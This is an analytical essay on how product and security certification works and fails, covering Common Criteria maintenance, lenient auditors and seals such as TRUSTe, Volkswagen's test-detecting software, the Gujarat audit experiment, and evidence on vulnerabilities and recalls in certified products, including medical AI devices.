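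When a maker updates a product certified under Common Criteria, it analyses what it changed and proposes classifying the change as minor or major, and the certification body decides. A minor change does not reduce confidence in the product, so the certificate stays valid and the certification body publishes a short maintenance report. A major change might reduce confidence, so the laboratory has to evaluate the product again, reusing whatever earlier results still apply.

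Security fixes tend to count as major changes, which are more expensive. The European Commission gives a change that resolves an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), the international rules from the board that develops Common Criteria, allows a bug fix to be either minor or major because its effects are hard to predict. (Sweden's certification body now uses a 2024 edition, according to CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025).) This caution matches Littlewood's advice to treat a repaired program as new, but it also means that the updates customers need most are the most likely to need a new evaluation.

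The EU offers a way around this if the maker had its patching procedure evaluated along with the original product. The maker can then release a patch first and has five working days to take the next step:

- If the patch affects only functions outside the evaluated part of the product, the maker reports it and the certificate does not change.
- If it makes a minor change that the maker and the certification body had agreed in advance, the laboratory reviews it.
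- If it fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects on security, the laboratory has to re-evaluate the product, but customers can use the patch in the meantime.

This is a sensible compromise, but it leaves out major changes that fix less critical vulnerabilities. Those must go through the ordinary review, which seems wrong for moderate flaws because attackers can often combine several of them into a serious attack.

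Maintenance also doesn't always result in a repair. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 maintenance updates for products in which someone had found a vulnerability after certification. In one case, the maker left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the guidance so that users would keep it switched off. In another, the maker took three years to fix three flaws that were already public when the product was certified. Several makers argued that the flaws were outside the scope of the evaluation. Outsiders can't check this reasoning because the makers' analyses are confidential.

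### Delays, expiry and repeat checks

Some products change faster than laboratories can evaluate them. Microsoft (2021) first drafted its security target for the May 2020 update of Windows 10 in March 2020 and finished it in June 2021. Microsoft stopped supporting that update for most users in December 2021, so most users who waited for the finished target had about six months of support left. Shapiro said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that Common Criteria evaluation was no worse than other kinds of inspection but "not cost-effective", a criticism that is hard to answer for a product with a new version every six months.

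Certificates also expire. An EUCC certificate lasts at most five years unless the national authority approves a longer period. Under the 2021 international rules, makers can generally add minor updates to a certificate for up to two years. In Japan, makers have to apply at least three months before the certificate expires, according to IPA, the government agency that runs the scheme. A fixed expiry date is easy to administer, but someone could discover a serious attack the day after certification.

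Makers can therefore ask the laboratory to test an unchanged product against newer attacks. Under the international rules, if the product fails, the maker can publish the level of attack that it still withstands and keep the certificate until it expires. If the maker keeps the result private, the certificate is no longer valid. The EU is stricter and requires its certification bodies to withdraw the certificate after a failure, though they may issue a new one with a different scope.

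A new attack can force action on products that are already certified. In 2024 a researcher demonstrated EUCLEAK, an attack that extracts secret signing keys from Infineon chips by measuring tiny differences in how long a calculation takes. It required physical access and expensive equipment. Germany's security agency had certified some of the affected products, and heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that the agency issued three new certificates for security chips with updated software. A new certificate does not repair chips already in use, and the agency acknowledged that customers might be unable to update some products and would have to manage the risk in other ways.

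Certifiers of organisations rely more on repeat visits. Certificates for ISO 27001 and its AI management counterpart, ISO/IEC 42001, normally last three years, and auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit. SOC 2 reports have no such cycle, but each covers a past period, so customers generally expect a new one every year. Repeat audits can show that a company still follows its procedures, but they don't replace checks of each software release, and there may be hundreds of releases between two audits.

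### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers agree with it on a plan for future changes before a product goes on sale. Congress gave it explicit authority to do this in 2022. The plans can cover changes that would normally need a new application, including some that could significantly affect safety, according to *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance* from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

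The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out what the maker of an AI device should submit in a plan for changing it. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The methods cover choosing data, retraining, measuring performance and delivering the update. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without asking for approval again.

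The maker of Fibresolve, an AI system that helps doctors diagnose a form of lung scarring, has updated it in this way. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes the conditions for the update. The new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original, both for recognising patients with the disease and for ruling it out in others. The maker also had to test it on patients whose data was not used in retraining, and show that it was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

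Keeping the original targets matters because small losses can add up. If each update were allowed to be two percentage points less accurate than the last, five updates could lower accuracy by ten points without any of them failing. Fibresolve's overall accuracy has a fixed minimum, but comparing each group's accuracy only with the previous version's could still allow a slow decline for some patients. The Japanese Common Criteria scheme guards against a similar problem by asking makers to consider the total change since certification as well as the latest change.

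Few makers have used these plans so far. Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 had one, and 15 of those were in radiology, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The maker has to do extra work before the first sale and know by then what it will want to change. It also needs a measure of success that will still apply after the update, which is easier to find for a program that looks for one disease in a scan than for a chatbot that answers any medical question. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

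## Who pays the certifier and how certification goes wrong

The maker of a firewall chooses and pays the laboratory that evaluates it, and companies that want a SOC 2 report likewise hire their own auditors. The customers who rely on the result usually neither pay the evaluator nor help choose it. An evaluator that fails many products can therefore lose business to a more lenient one, which may never hear from the people harmed by a product it should have failed.

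A maker can seek an easier evaluation by choosing a lenient laboratory, without having to find a corrupt one. Murdoch and colleagues give the examples of a laboratory that asks fewer questions or works faster. Common Criteria guards against this with a separate certification body and the government's power to revoke the licence of a laboratory whose work is consistently poor. But as of 2012, Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, and laboratories with high standards were complaining that those standards had lost them business.

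### What a lenient check does to a mark

A lenient check can make a safety mark much less informative, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 30% of the products on a market are safe, and a check passes 95% of safe products and 40% of unsafe ones. If 1,000 products apply in the same proportions, 285 of the 300 safe ones pass, and so do 280 of the 700 unsafe ones. Only about half of the products with the mark are then safe. If the check passed only 5% of unsafe products, 89% of those with the mark would be safe.

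So far we have assumed that applicants are typical of the market. But makers of worse products tend to seek a mark more eagerly, because it brings them trust they could not otherwise earn, while makers with good reputations may gain little from one. This is called adverse selection. If it reduces the share of safe products among applicants to 15%, a product that passes the lenient check is no more likely to be safe than one picked at random from the market.

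| Safe share of applicants | Unsafe products that pass | Safe share of marked products |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 30% | 5% | 89% |
| 15% | 40% | 30% |
| 15% | 5% | 77% |

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) uses Bayes' rule to show that a mark should raise a buyer's confidence only if safe products are more likely to receive it than unsafe ones. The lenient check passes safe products about 2.4 times as often as unsafe ones, so its mark is no longer evidence of safety once unsafe products are about 2.4 times as likely as safe ones to be submitted. For the strict check, they would have to be 19 times as likely.

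A lenient check becomes even less reliable when makers can shop around for a laboratory. If the maker of an unsafe product can go to a second laboratory after failing at the first, the product's chance of passing rises from 40% to 64%, and a third attempt raises it to 78%. When every maker in the original example can try three times, only 35% of marked products are safe. These figures assume that the laboratories' verdicts are independent, which is too pessimistic, because the next laboratory will often notice the same flaw. They also assume that buyers never learn about the failures.

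### The TRUSTe seal

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year, and Microsoft and eBay displayed them. Edelman compared 924 popular sites that had the seal with about 528,000 that did not, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board Edelman disclosed sitting. SiteAdvisor's automated systems gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed. They also checked the programs each site offered for spyware by installing them. By these tests, 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

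Sites with downloads and sign-up forms have more ways to fail such tests, and their operators may also be more likely to want a seal. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only these sites. Those with the seal were still significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. The rejection rate is a weak defence, because a certifier that rejected 12% of applicants at random would give buyers no information. TRUSTe could more reasonably have objected that the tests covered things it had never promised. Its rules did not limit how much email a site could send or forbid downloads that contained spyware, so a site could obey every rule and still fail the tests. But that objection would not have helped consumers who took the seal as a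 sign that a site was safe.

Edelman had no data on rejected applicants, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of bad applicants from that of weak checks. Plenty of other evidence shows that the checks were weak. TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' descriptions of their own practices and had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and did not require any member to change anything in response. In 2004 it cleared Gratis Internet after users complained. A later case brought by New York's attorney general revealed that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its privacy policy.

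If buyers eventually learn that a seal is worthless, sites should stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that buyers learn slowly, which lets later members profit from the reputation of the first ones. TRUSTe's membership lists fit this explanation. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of members in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. (These figures cover all members, not just popular sites, and judge past members by their later behaviour.)

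In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed private seals as an alternative to regulating online privacy. In November 2014 it accused TRUSTe of deceiving consumers. When it approved the final order, the FTC (2015) restated its allegation that TRUSTe had failed to carry out promised annual reviews more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The FTC also said that TRUSTe let websites describe it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit business in 2008 (Los Angeles Times, *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*, 2014).

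TRUSTe settled for $200,000 and accepted a ban on misrepresenting its certification process. The payment came to less than $200 for each missed review, a small fraction of TRUSTe's highest annual fee. The bad publicity may have cost the company more, but the payment alone would hardly make skipping reviews unprofitable.

A competing privacy seal, BBBOnLine, evaluated applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. In Edelman's data, only 3 of its 287 certified sites (about 1%) were untrustworthy. This is encouraging but could be luck, since a group of that size with the average rate of untrustworthy sites would have three or fewer about 7% of the time. The stricter process was also slow. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

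### Payment terminals

The Common Criteria protection profile for the PIN terminals shops use to take card payments requires a terminal to detect, or otherwise withstand, the addition of a device that records PINs. Murdoch and colleagues examined the Ingenico i3300, which its maker advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. The terminal had a compartment at the back large enough for such a device. To connect it, a criminal only had to cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a wire that carried unencrypted PINs.

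Murdoch and colleagues asked for the certification report and the name of the laboratory, both of which should be public under Common Criteria, and got neither. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no certification body had been involved. APACS, the British banks' trade association, ran this arrangement and called the approved terminals "Common Criteria evaluated" rather than "certified". Few shopkeepers would notice the difference, and some makers advertised their terminals as certified anyway. Without a certification body, nobody checked the laboratory's work, and outsiders could not complain about the laboratory because they did not know its name.

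Bank customers often bore the losses from a bad evaluation. When they disputed a payment, banks sometimes accused them of carelessness or even fraud, and asked courts to treat the terminal's certification as evidence. The banks frequently withheld the evaluation reports, so customers could not have an expert check them for gaps. A weak certificate may be worse than none here, because it helps shift the loss onto someone who had no part in choosing the terminal or the laboratory.

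### The allegations against Delve

Delve is an American start-up that sells software to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar credentials. Two students who left MIT in 2023 founded it, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. In 2026, anonymous posts under the name DeepDelver, purportedly by former customers, accused Delve of generating fake compliance reports.

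The trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights reports that DeepDelver examined 494 SOC 2 reports and claimed that 493 were nearly identical, down to the same grammatical errors. It also describes an allegation that draft reports contained the auditor's conclusions before the customer had submitted any evidence. In *Delve*, DeepDelver also claimed that when customers objected to an auditor, the company would switch to another that was just as bad.

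Delve denies the allegations. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, said the posts relied on fabricated claims and selected screenshots, and he and his co-founder called them "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to The Tech. Delve attributed the similarities between reports to standard templates, according to a newsletter from the business magazine Inc. Kaushik also admitted that Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Delve promised to remove substandard audit firms from its network and offered customers free repeat audits, according to the Mexican university UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, parted ways with it in April.

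These allegations are still disputed, and they are not equally serious. Companies that use the same software could easily end up with similar wording, including the same mistakes. But templates would not explain an auditor reaching conclusions before seeing any evidence. If that happened, the reports were worthless even for customers whose security was good.

Whether or not the allegations against Delve are true, a company that needs a SOC 2 report to close a sale has reason to prefer the fastest supplier. If that supplier also recommends the auditor, the auditor depends on the company for the current fee and on the supplier for future work. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver declines to judge the allegations but argues that oversight has not kept up with demand for fast, cheap reports.

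### Certification by the maker's own employees

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected employees of an aircraft manufacturer do some certification work on its behalf. This makes sense because the manufacturer's engineers know the design best and the FAA could not practically repeat all of their work. But these employees represent the regulator while their salaries and careers depend on the manufacturer.

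Boeing's 737 MAX shows how certification can go wrong. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and a program called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing it down. During development, Boeing had increased the maximum distance MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. In 2019, a review by aviation authorities from several countries found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

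Delegation was not the only cause. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training airline pilots need. A regulator that did all the certification work itself could also have been deceived, but with more of its own engineers studying MCAS, it would have had a better chance of noticing that the program had become more powerful.

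### Products built to pass the test

A product that detects when it is being tested can mislead even an honest, independent evaluator. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting its diesel cars with software that did this. Official emissions tests took place on rollers in a laboratory and followed a fixed pattern of speeds. The software detected a test from signs such as the car's speed and steering wheel position, and then turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

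The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they covered only the cars' behaviour during tests. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by fitting portable equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Paying the laboratories differently would not have revealed it. A fixed, public test procedure is fair to manufacturers and makes results comparable, but a dishonest manufacturer can also use it to learn exactly what its software has to recognise.

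### Paying auditors differently

The best evidence on how to fix the incentives comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Factories with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and reported emissions to the regulator. The rules were already strict. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their approval every two years, no audit firm could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet factories and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some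 auditors were presumably making up the numbers.

The experiment covered 473 factories. A random half stayed in the existing system, and the other half had four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineers from an independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The auditors knew about the 20% but not which readings it would include.
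- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the existing system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than an implausibly clean result. The changes reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditors who worked in both groups of factories at once reported more truthfully in the factories with the new rules, so the improvement did not come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

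Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. This is unusually strong evidence that better auditing can change companies' behavior as well as their audit reports. In the invented example of 1,000 products, cutting false passes by 80%, from 40% to 8%, would raise the share of marked products that are safe from 50% to 84%.

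The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. Better pay alone seems unlikely to be enough, since an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was fairly high.

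Repeat checks are effective against auditors who cheat habitually, because each false report is another chance to be caught. If each report has a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who falsifies one report has an 80% chance of escaping, but one who falsifies ten has only an 11% chance.

Software certifiers could copy the central fund and random assignment more easily than the repeat checks. Those two measures would stop vendors from shopping for a lenient laboratory, although the certifier would need enough competent laboratories for each kind of product. A second team can measure a factory's smoke in a day, but a Common Criteria evaluation is too slow and expensive to repeat often. Two honest laboratories might also disagree, because finding vulnerabilities depends partly on skill and luck.

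Planting flaws would be a cheaper check. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. A certification body could likewise send laboratories a product with known vulnerabilities and count how many they find. This would directly measure how often a laboratory passes an unsafe product, which a buyer needs to know and almost no scheme publishes. The laboratories must not be able to tell these products from ordinary ones, or they will work harder on them.

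### Liability, publication and retesting

Edelman suggests making certifiers liable when they fail to take reasonable care. TRUSTe instead used its terms to forbid users to rely on its certifications. Liability would work best when a certifier skips a step it had promised, such as an annual review, because a court can establish whether the review took place. It would work less well when a laboratory does the evaluation but misses a flaw, since careful laboratories miss flaws too. The damage from one flaw in widely used software could also far exceed what a small laboratory could pay, so laboratories would need insurance. That might be useful, because the insurer would have a reason to check the laboratory's work.

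Publishing reports is cheaper and gives outsiders a chance to find problems. Few customers will read the reports, but researchers, competitors and journalists might. Edelman could show how rarely TRUSTe acted on complaints only because TRUSTe published a count of them. TRUSTe had stopped updating the count in 2004 and resumed in 2006, after a draft of Edelman's study circulated. Edelman therefore proposes that regulators require certifiers to publish complaints, or collect the complaints themselves. Certification bodies could also publish failed evaluations, which would make it much harder for a maker to try one laboratory after another. A notice could state that a product failed without describing the flaw, since makers would object to showing attackers where to look.

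The accounting profession already checks its auditors through peer review, in which one firm examines another's work. In May 2026, the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* urged reviewers to watch for the risks that come with a growing volume of SOC 2 work. This is worth doing, but firms generally choose and pay their own peer reviewers, so the reviewers have a similar conflict of interest.

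Random retesting after sale is the most useful addition to software certification, because it can catch both lenient evaluators and products that behave differently under test. The tester should buy the product anonymously, install the version customers receive, and use it in ways the maker cannot predict. Without repeating the whole evaluation, a few days of attacks on a randomly chosen camera could reveal that its maker had stopped fixing known flaws, or that the laboratory should never have passed it.

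## Whether certified software has fewer faults

Lenient laboratories and weak audits are reasons to doubt a certificate, but they don't show how certified products perform in use. A buyer choosing between two cameras only needs to know whether marked products have fewer faults. If careful makers were more likely to seek the mark, it would help that buyer even if the evaluation didn't improve the products. A regulator who wants to make the mark compulsory needs to know whether certification itself reduces faults, because careless makers would then have to apply too.

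### Known vulnerabilities in certified products

The broadest evidence on Common Criteria comes from Janovsky and colleagues, who collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates. They compared these with the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists publicly known vulnerabilities and the products they affect. The two sources share no product numbers, so a program matched certificates to database records with the same maker and main version number and a similar product name. Two researchers checked the results for 100 certificates and judged 89% of the matches correct.

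The program linked 362 certificates, about 7% of the total, to at least one vulnerability. Of these, 88 were active and 274 archived. The true share is probably higher, because the program could find vulnerabilities only for the 684 certificates that matched a product record. Slightly more than half of those 684 had a vulnerability, but that share is probably too high for certified products in general, since a product is more likely to have a record if someone has reported a flaw in it.

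About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified, so the laboratory may have had no way of knowing about them. The other 41% were already public, but some of those may be false alarms, because the certified version may have included a fix that its documents don't mention.

The certified products had ordinary kinds of faults. The most common were buffer overflows, a type of memory fault, followed by failures to check input properly. The eight most common types in a study of open-source software were all among the 15 most common in certified products.

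Janovsky and colleagues also tested whether products that had received more scrutiny had fewer or milder vulnerabilities, counting only vulnerabilities that became public while the certificate was valid. They used rank correlation, which runs from −1 (more scrutiny always goes with fewer or milder vulnerabilities) through 0 (no relationship) to 1.

| What the evaluation required more of | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
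|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Control over product versions and parts | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Search for vulnerabilities | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Procedure for fixing flaws | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Software certified at a higher assurance level therefore tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, but hardly fewer of them. The correlation of −0.28 with severity, when squared, gives 0.08, so the level accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the severity rankings. Software whose makers had procedures for fixing flaws tended to have slightly more vulnerabilities, perhaps because these makers publish more of the flaws they fix.

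These correlations don't adjust for the type of product. A specialised device gives attackers fewer ways to cause serious damage than a general-purpose operating system, whatever their certification levels. If makers of specialised devices also tend to choose higher levels, severity would fall as the level rises even if the extra scrutiny had no effect. The severity figures also leave out products with no known vulnerabilities, which may include the best ones.

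A maker can update a certificate without repairing a known flaw. Janovsky and colleagues found this in some of the 25 maintenance updates they examined. Certificates also seem to rarely end early because of a public vulnerability. Of 43 certificates valid for less than a year, only two belonged to products with a known vulnerability.

### What the counts leave out

The database contains only flaws that somebody found and reported. Janovsky and colleagues found just two distinct vulnerabilities in certified smart cards, affecting 23 certificates. They concluded that the industry mostly reports its flaws elsewhere, so they left smart cards out of the correlations. Counts for other products depend partly on popularity. A widely used operating system attracts far more researchers than an obscure firewall, so it can have more known faults even if it is safer.

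Another problem is that the study counts vulnerabilities anywhere in a product, including parts that no laboratory examined. The evaluation of one certified network camera assumed that attackers could not connect anything malicious to the local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the camera's network interface. The study would count a flaw in that interface against the camera, even though it would not show that the laboratory had made a mistake. Janovsky and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that users expect a certificate to cover the whole product. The approach is reasonable for judging what a mark is worth to a buyer.

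The study's biggest limitation is its lack of a comparison group of uncertified products. Finding known vulnerabilities in 7% of certified firewalls would count in favor of certification if the figure for similar uncertified firewalls were 20%, but not if it were 3%. The study can suggest which kinds of scrutiny are worthwhile, but it can't show whether certification as a whole reduces faults.

### The flaw that 80 evaluations missed

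In September 2024, the security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack that exploits a weakness in the cryptographic library Infineon supplies with its chips. The weakness had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of Common Criteria. The affected products include YubiKey 5 security keys, which people plug into a computer to prove their identity when they log in, and chips that protect computers as they start up.

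If the 80 evaluations had been independent, the 3/n rule would imply that a flaw they all missed probably had less than a 4% chance of being found in each. But they were probably far from independent, since laboratories reuse earlier results and the chips shared much of their code. Eighty certificates for related products may therefore give little more assurance than a few.

The laboratories had access to the library's source code, while Thomas Roche, the researcher who found the flaw, did not. But Roche worked on the project on and off for more than two years. He also knew of no earlier attack of this kind on the algorithm, so the laboratories had no published example to check against. An evaluation can be good at finding known types of weakness and still miss a new one.

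The danger to users is limited. An attacker needs physical access to the key, expensive equipment, custom software and considerable skill, and has to repeat part of the work for each account. NinjaLab advises people to keep using their keys, because the main purpose of a key is to stop phishing, in which a fake website tricks someone into revealing login details. Phishing is much more common than this attack.

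According to Roche's full report, owners usually cannot update the library on chips already in use, so most vulnerable devices will stay vulnerable until someone replaces them. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, had switched new keys to its own library by May 2024, four months before the flaw became public.

After certifying the updated chips, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security told heise online that it was still analysing other products that use Infineon's chips and libraries. It made companies that build certified chips into their own products responsible for telling customers about possible updates. *Yubikey cloning attack*, heise online's report, says the office also concluded that German identity cards, passports and residence permits were safe from the published attack. Some of these documents contain Infineon chips, but none combines them with Infineon's library.

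ROCA, an earlier flaw in Infineon's software, caused more disruption. It became public in 2017 and concerned how certified chips generated keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method. Estonia's identity cards, which Estonians could use to vote online, contained an affected chip. All EU member states had received a warning on 20 June, but it named two other products and did not name Infineon. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before municipal elections.

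It was hard to tell from public records which other products had the flaw. The vulnerability database initially mentioned only security chips in computers and left out most of the affected smart cards. Janovsky and colleagues' tool later linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 more that referred to those certificates. Some of these references may be harmless, but an investigator can use them as a starting list. Certification documents can therefore help limit the damage from a flaw even when certification did not prevent it.

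Two certified parts can be unsafe together. Janovsky and colleagues describe another case, in which a certified smart card used a certified cryptographic library with two sets of functions, one secure and one fast. According to the documents, the fast functions lacked certain protections. The card's developers had probably used them by mistake.

### The record of certified aircraft

The best-known evidence for certification comes from airliners. They have relied on certified software for decades, and crashes in which it played a major part are very rare. In the two 737 MAX crashes, the flight-control software MCAS broadly did what Boeing had designed it to do, but the design was wrong. This record suggests that aviation's certification methods are better at making code match its requirements than at ensuring that the requirements are safe.

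A good record can support one claim about reliability without supporting a stricter one. If a type of aircraft had flown 100 million hours without a catastrophic software failure, its rate of such failures would very probably be below one in 33 million hours, by the 3/n rule. This would support a claim that the aircraft type met Rushby's example goal of no more than one catastrophe in 10 million hours, but it would not show that each individual system met its own target of one failure in a billion hours.

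All airliner makers must apply for certification, so the certified ones are not simply the more careful ones. But this also means there are no uncertified airliners to compare with. Aircraft have backup systems, trained pilots who can take over, and investigators who study every serious accident, and only a few experienced companies build them. Any of these could account for much of aviation's safety record. Pilots and backups also prevent some software faults from causing accidents, which keeps those faults out of accident statistics. The A340 whose fuel computers both failed in 2005 landed safely, so a count of crashes would leave it out. The record is good evidence that aviation's whole approach to safety works, but weak evidence that its software rules do.

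### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials, a certificate backed by the British government, covers how organisations set up and maintain their software, not the quality of that software. Certified organisations must have five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, defences against malware and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an assessor checks the organisation's answers to a questionnaire. The "Plus" version adds independent tests of the organisation's systems.

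Organisations certified under the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme make far fewer insurance claims for cyber attacks, according to official figures. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Annual Review 2022* put the difference at 60% for small and medium-sized businesses. *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the British science and technology ministry (DSIT), cites a figure of 80% from the following year's review. That figure compares certified organisations with others on the same insurance policy. By late 2024 the difference was 92%, according to *A decade of Cyber Essentials* by Anne W, an official at the centre. The cybersecurity minister used the 92% figure to argue that the scheme was working, The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports.

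The change from 60% to 92% is a reason for caution. It means certified organisations' claims fell from 40% of the uncertified rate to 8%, a fivefold improvement in about two years, while the basic set of controls stayed the same. Small numbers of claims or a change in which organisations were compared seem more likely explanations than a real improvement. The published figures don't include the number of claims, so outsiders can't check.

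The policies may also distort the comparison. The 92% figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that some certified organisations receive. This insurance covers up to £25,000 and is open only to organisations with turnover under £20 million. A certified firm with better insurance elsewhere might never claim on the free policy, even after a serious attack. Assured (2025) reports that insured firms in general rarely claim even when they could, because they worry about cost. This reluctance would not affect the comparison if it were equal in both groups, but nobody has shown that it is.

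Selection also affects the comparison. In DSIT's surveys, current and former certificate holders rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 for organisations that had never been certified. Certification may have increased their concern, but they also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the protections without the scheme. But 35% said they first became certified mainly because government contracts required it, so not all of them were volunteers who already cared about security.

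Selection could explain the whole 92% only if organisations that seek the certificate would have made just 8% as many claims as others without it. A difference that large seems unlikely, especially since many of them applied to win a contract. DSIT also cites a 2015 analysis of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet, in which the five protections mitigated 99%. That is good evidence that the protections work when organisations use them, but an organisation can adopt them without a certificate. Cyber Essentials probably reduces successful attacks, though by less than the 92% difference in claims.

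### Recalls of medical AI

Recalls are another measure of how products perform after a regulator has approved them. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA with the agency's recall database. Nearly all were cleared through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This route does not require the maker to test the device prospectively on people.

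Sixty of the devices (6.3%) were recalled at least once, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 109 were for incorrect diagnoses or measurements. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. Because some devices had many recalls, the 43% figure does not show how often a typical device was recalled in its first year. An estimated 96.6% of devices had no recall in their first year, and 91.8% had none in their first five.

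Lee and colleagues then compared devices by the clinical evidence their makers had reported. After adjusting for company type, medical specialty and clearance period, they found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If 4% of devices with reported validation had a recall, for example, this would imply about 10% of the others did.

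Healthcare Brew (2025) reports that the US health department said it could not confirm the study's numbers. That doesn't refute the study, which used public FDA records. A similar 2026 study, which followed 903 AI devices, is a more serious reason for caution because it found a weaker relationship. Devices with no information about clinical studies had an estimated 39% higher recall rate than those with published studies, but the uncertainty ranged from 16% lower to about 3.5 times as high. The two studies define clinical evidence differently, so they don't contradict each other, but the weaker result makes the figure of 2.8 look less certain.

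Careful makers may both run more clinical studies and build better devices, in which case requiring a study would help less than these figures suggest. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of faults. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push them to launch too early. Their devices may also have more users, who notice more problems. A company that monitors its products well may recall them more often than one that ignores complaints.

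All the devices in both studies had FDA authorisation, so neither study can show whether authorisation prevents faults. They do suggest that authorised devices differ in quality in ways the authorisation does not reveal. Lee and colleagues propose requiring prospective tests, or granting temporary clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. A temporary clearance seems suitable because recalls tend to come early, although patients would still be using the device while the maker collected the data.

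### A study that could isolate the effect of certification

To find out whether certification reduces faults, researchers need groups of products that differ only in whether their makers had the chance to certify them. The pollution experiment in Gujarat used random assignment to compare audit rules, and a study of software could do something similar:

1. Recruit makers who would like a certificate but have not yet applied. Pay for certification for a random half, and ask the others to wait until the study ends.
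2. Buy every product as an ordinary customer would, and have testers spend the same amount of time attacking each one without knowing which group it belongs to.
3. Compare the complete groups, including products that failed their evaluation or whose makers gave up.

Testing all the products equally would remove the differences in attention that distort vulnerability databases. The comparison would need to include products that failed certification, because dropping them would leave only the better products in the certified group and reintroduce selection bias. The researchers could separately compare the products that passed with the waiting group to learn what a buyer can infer from the mark.

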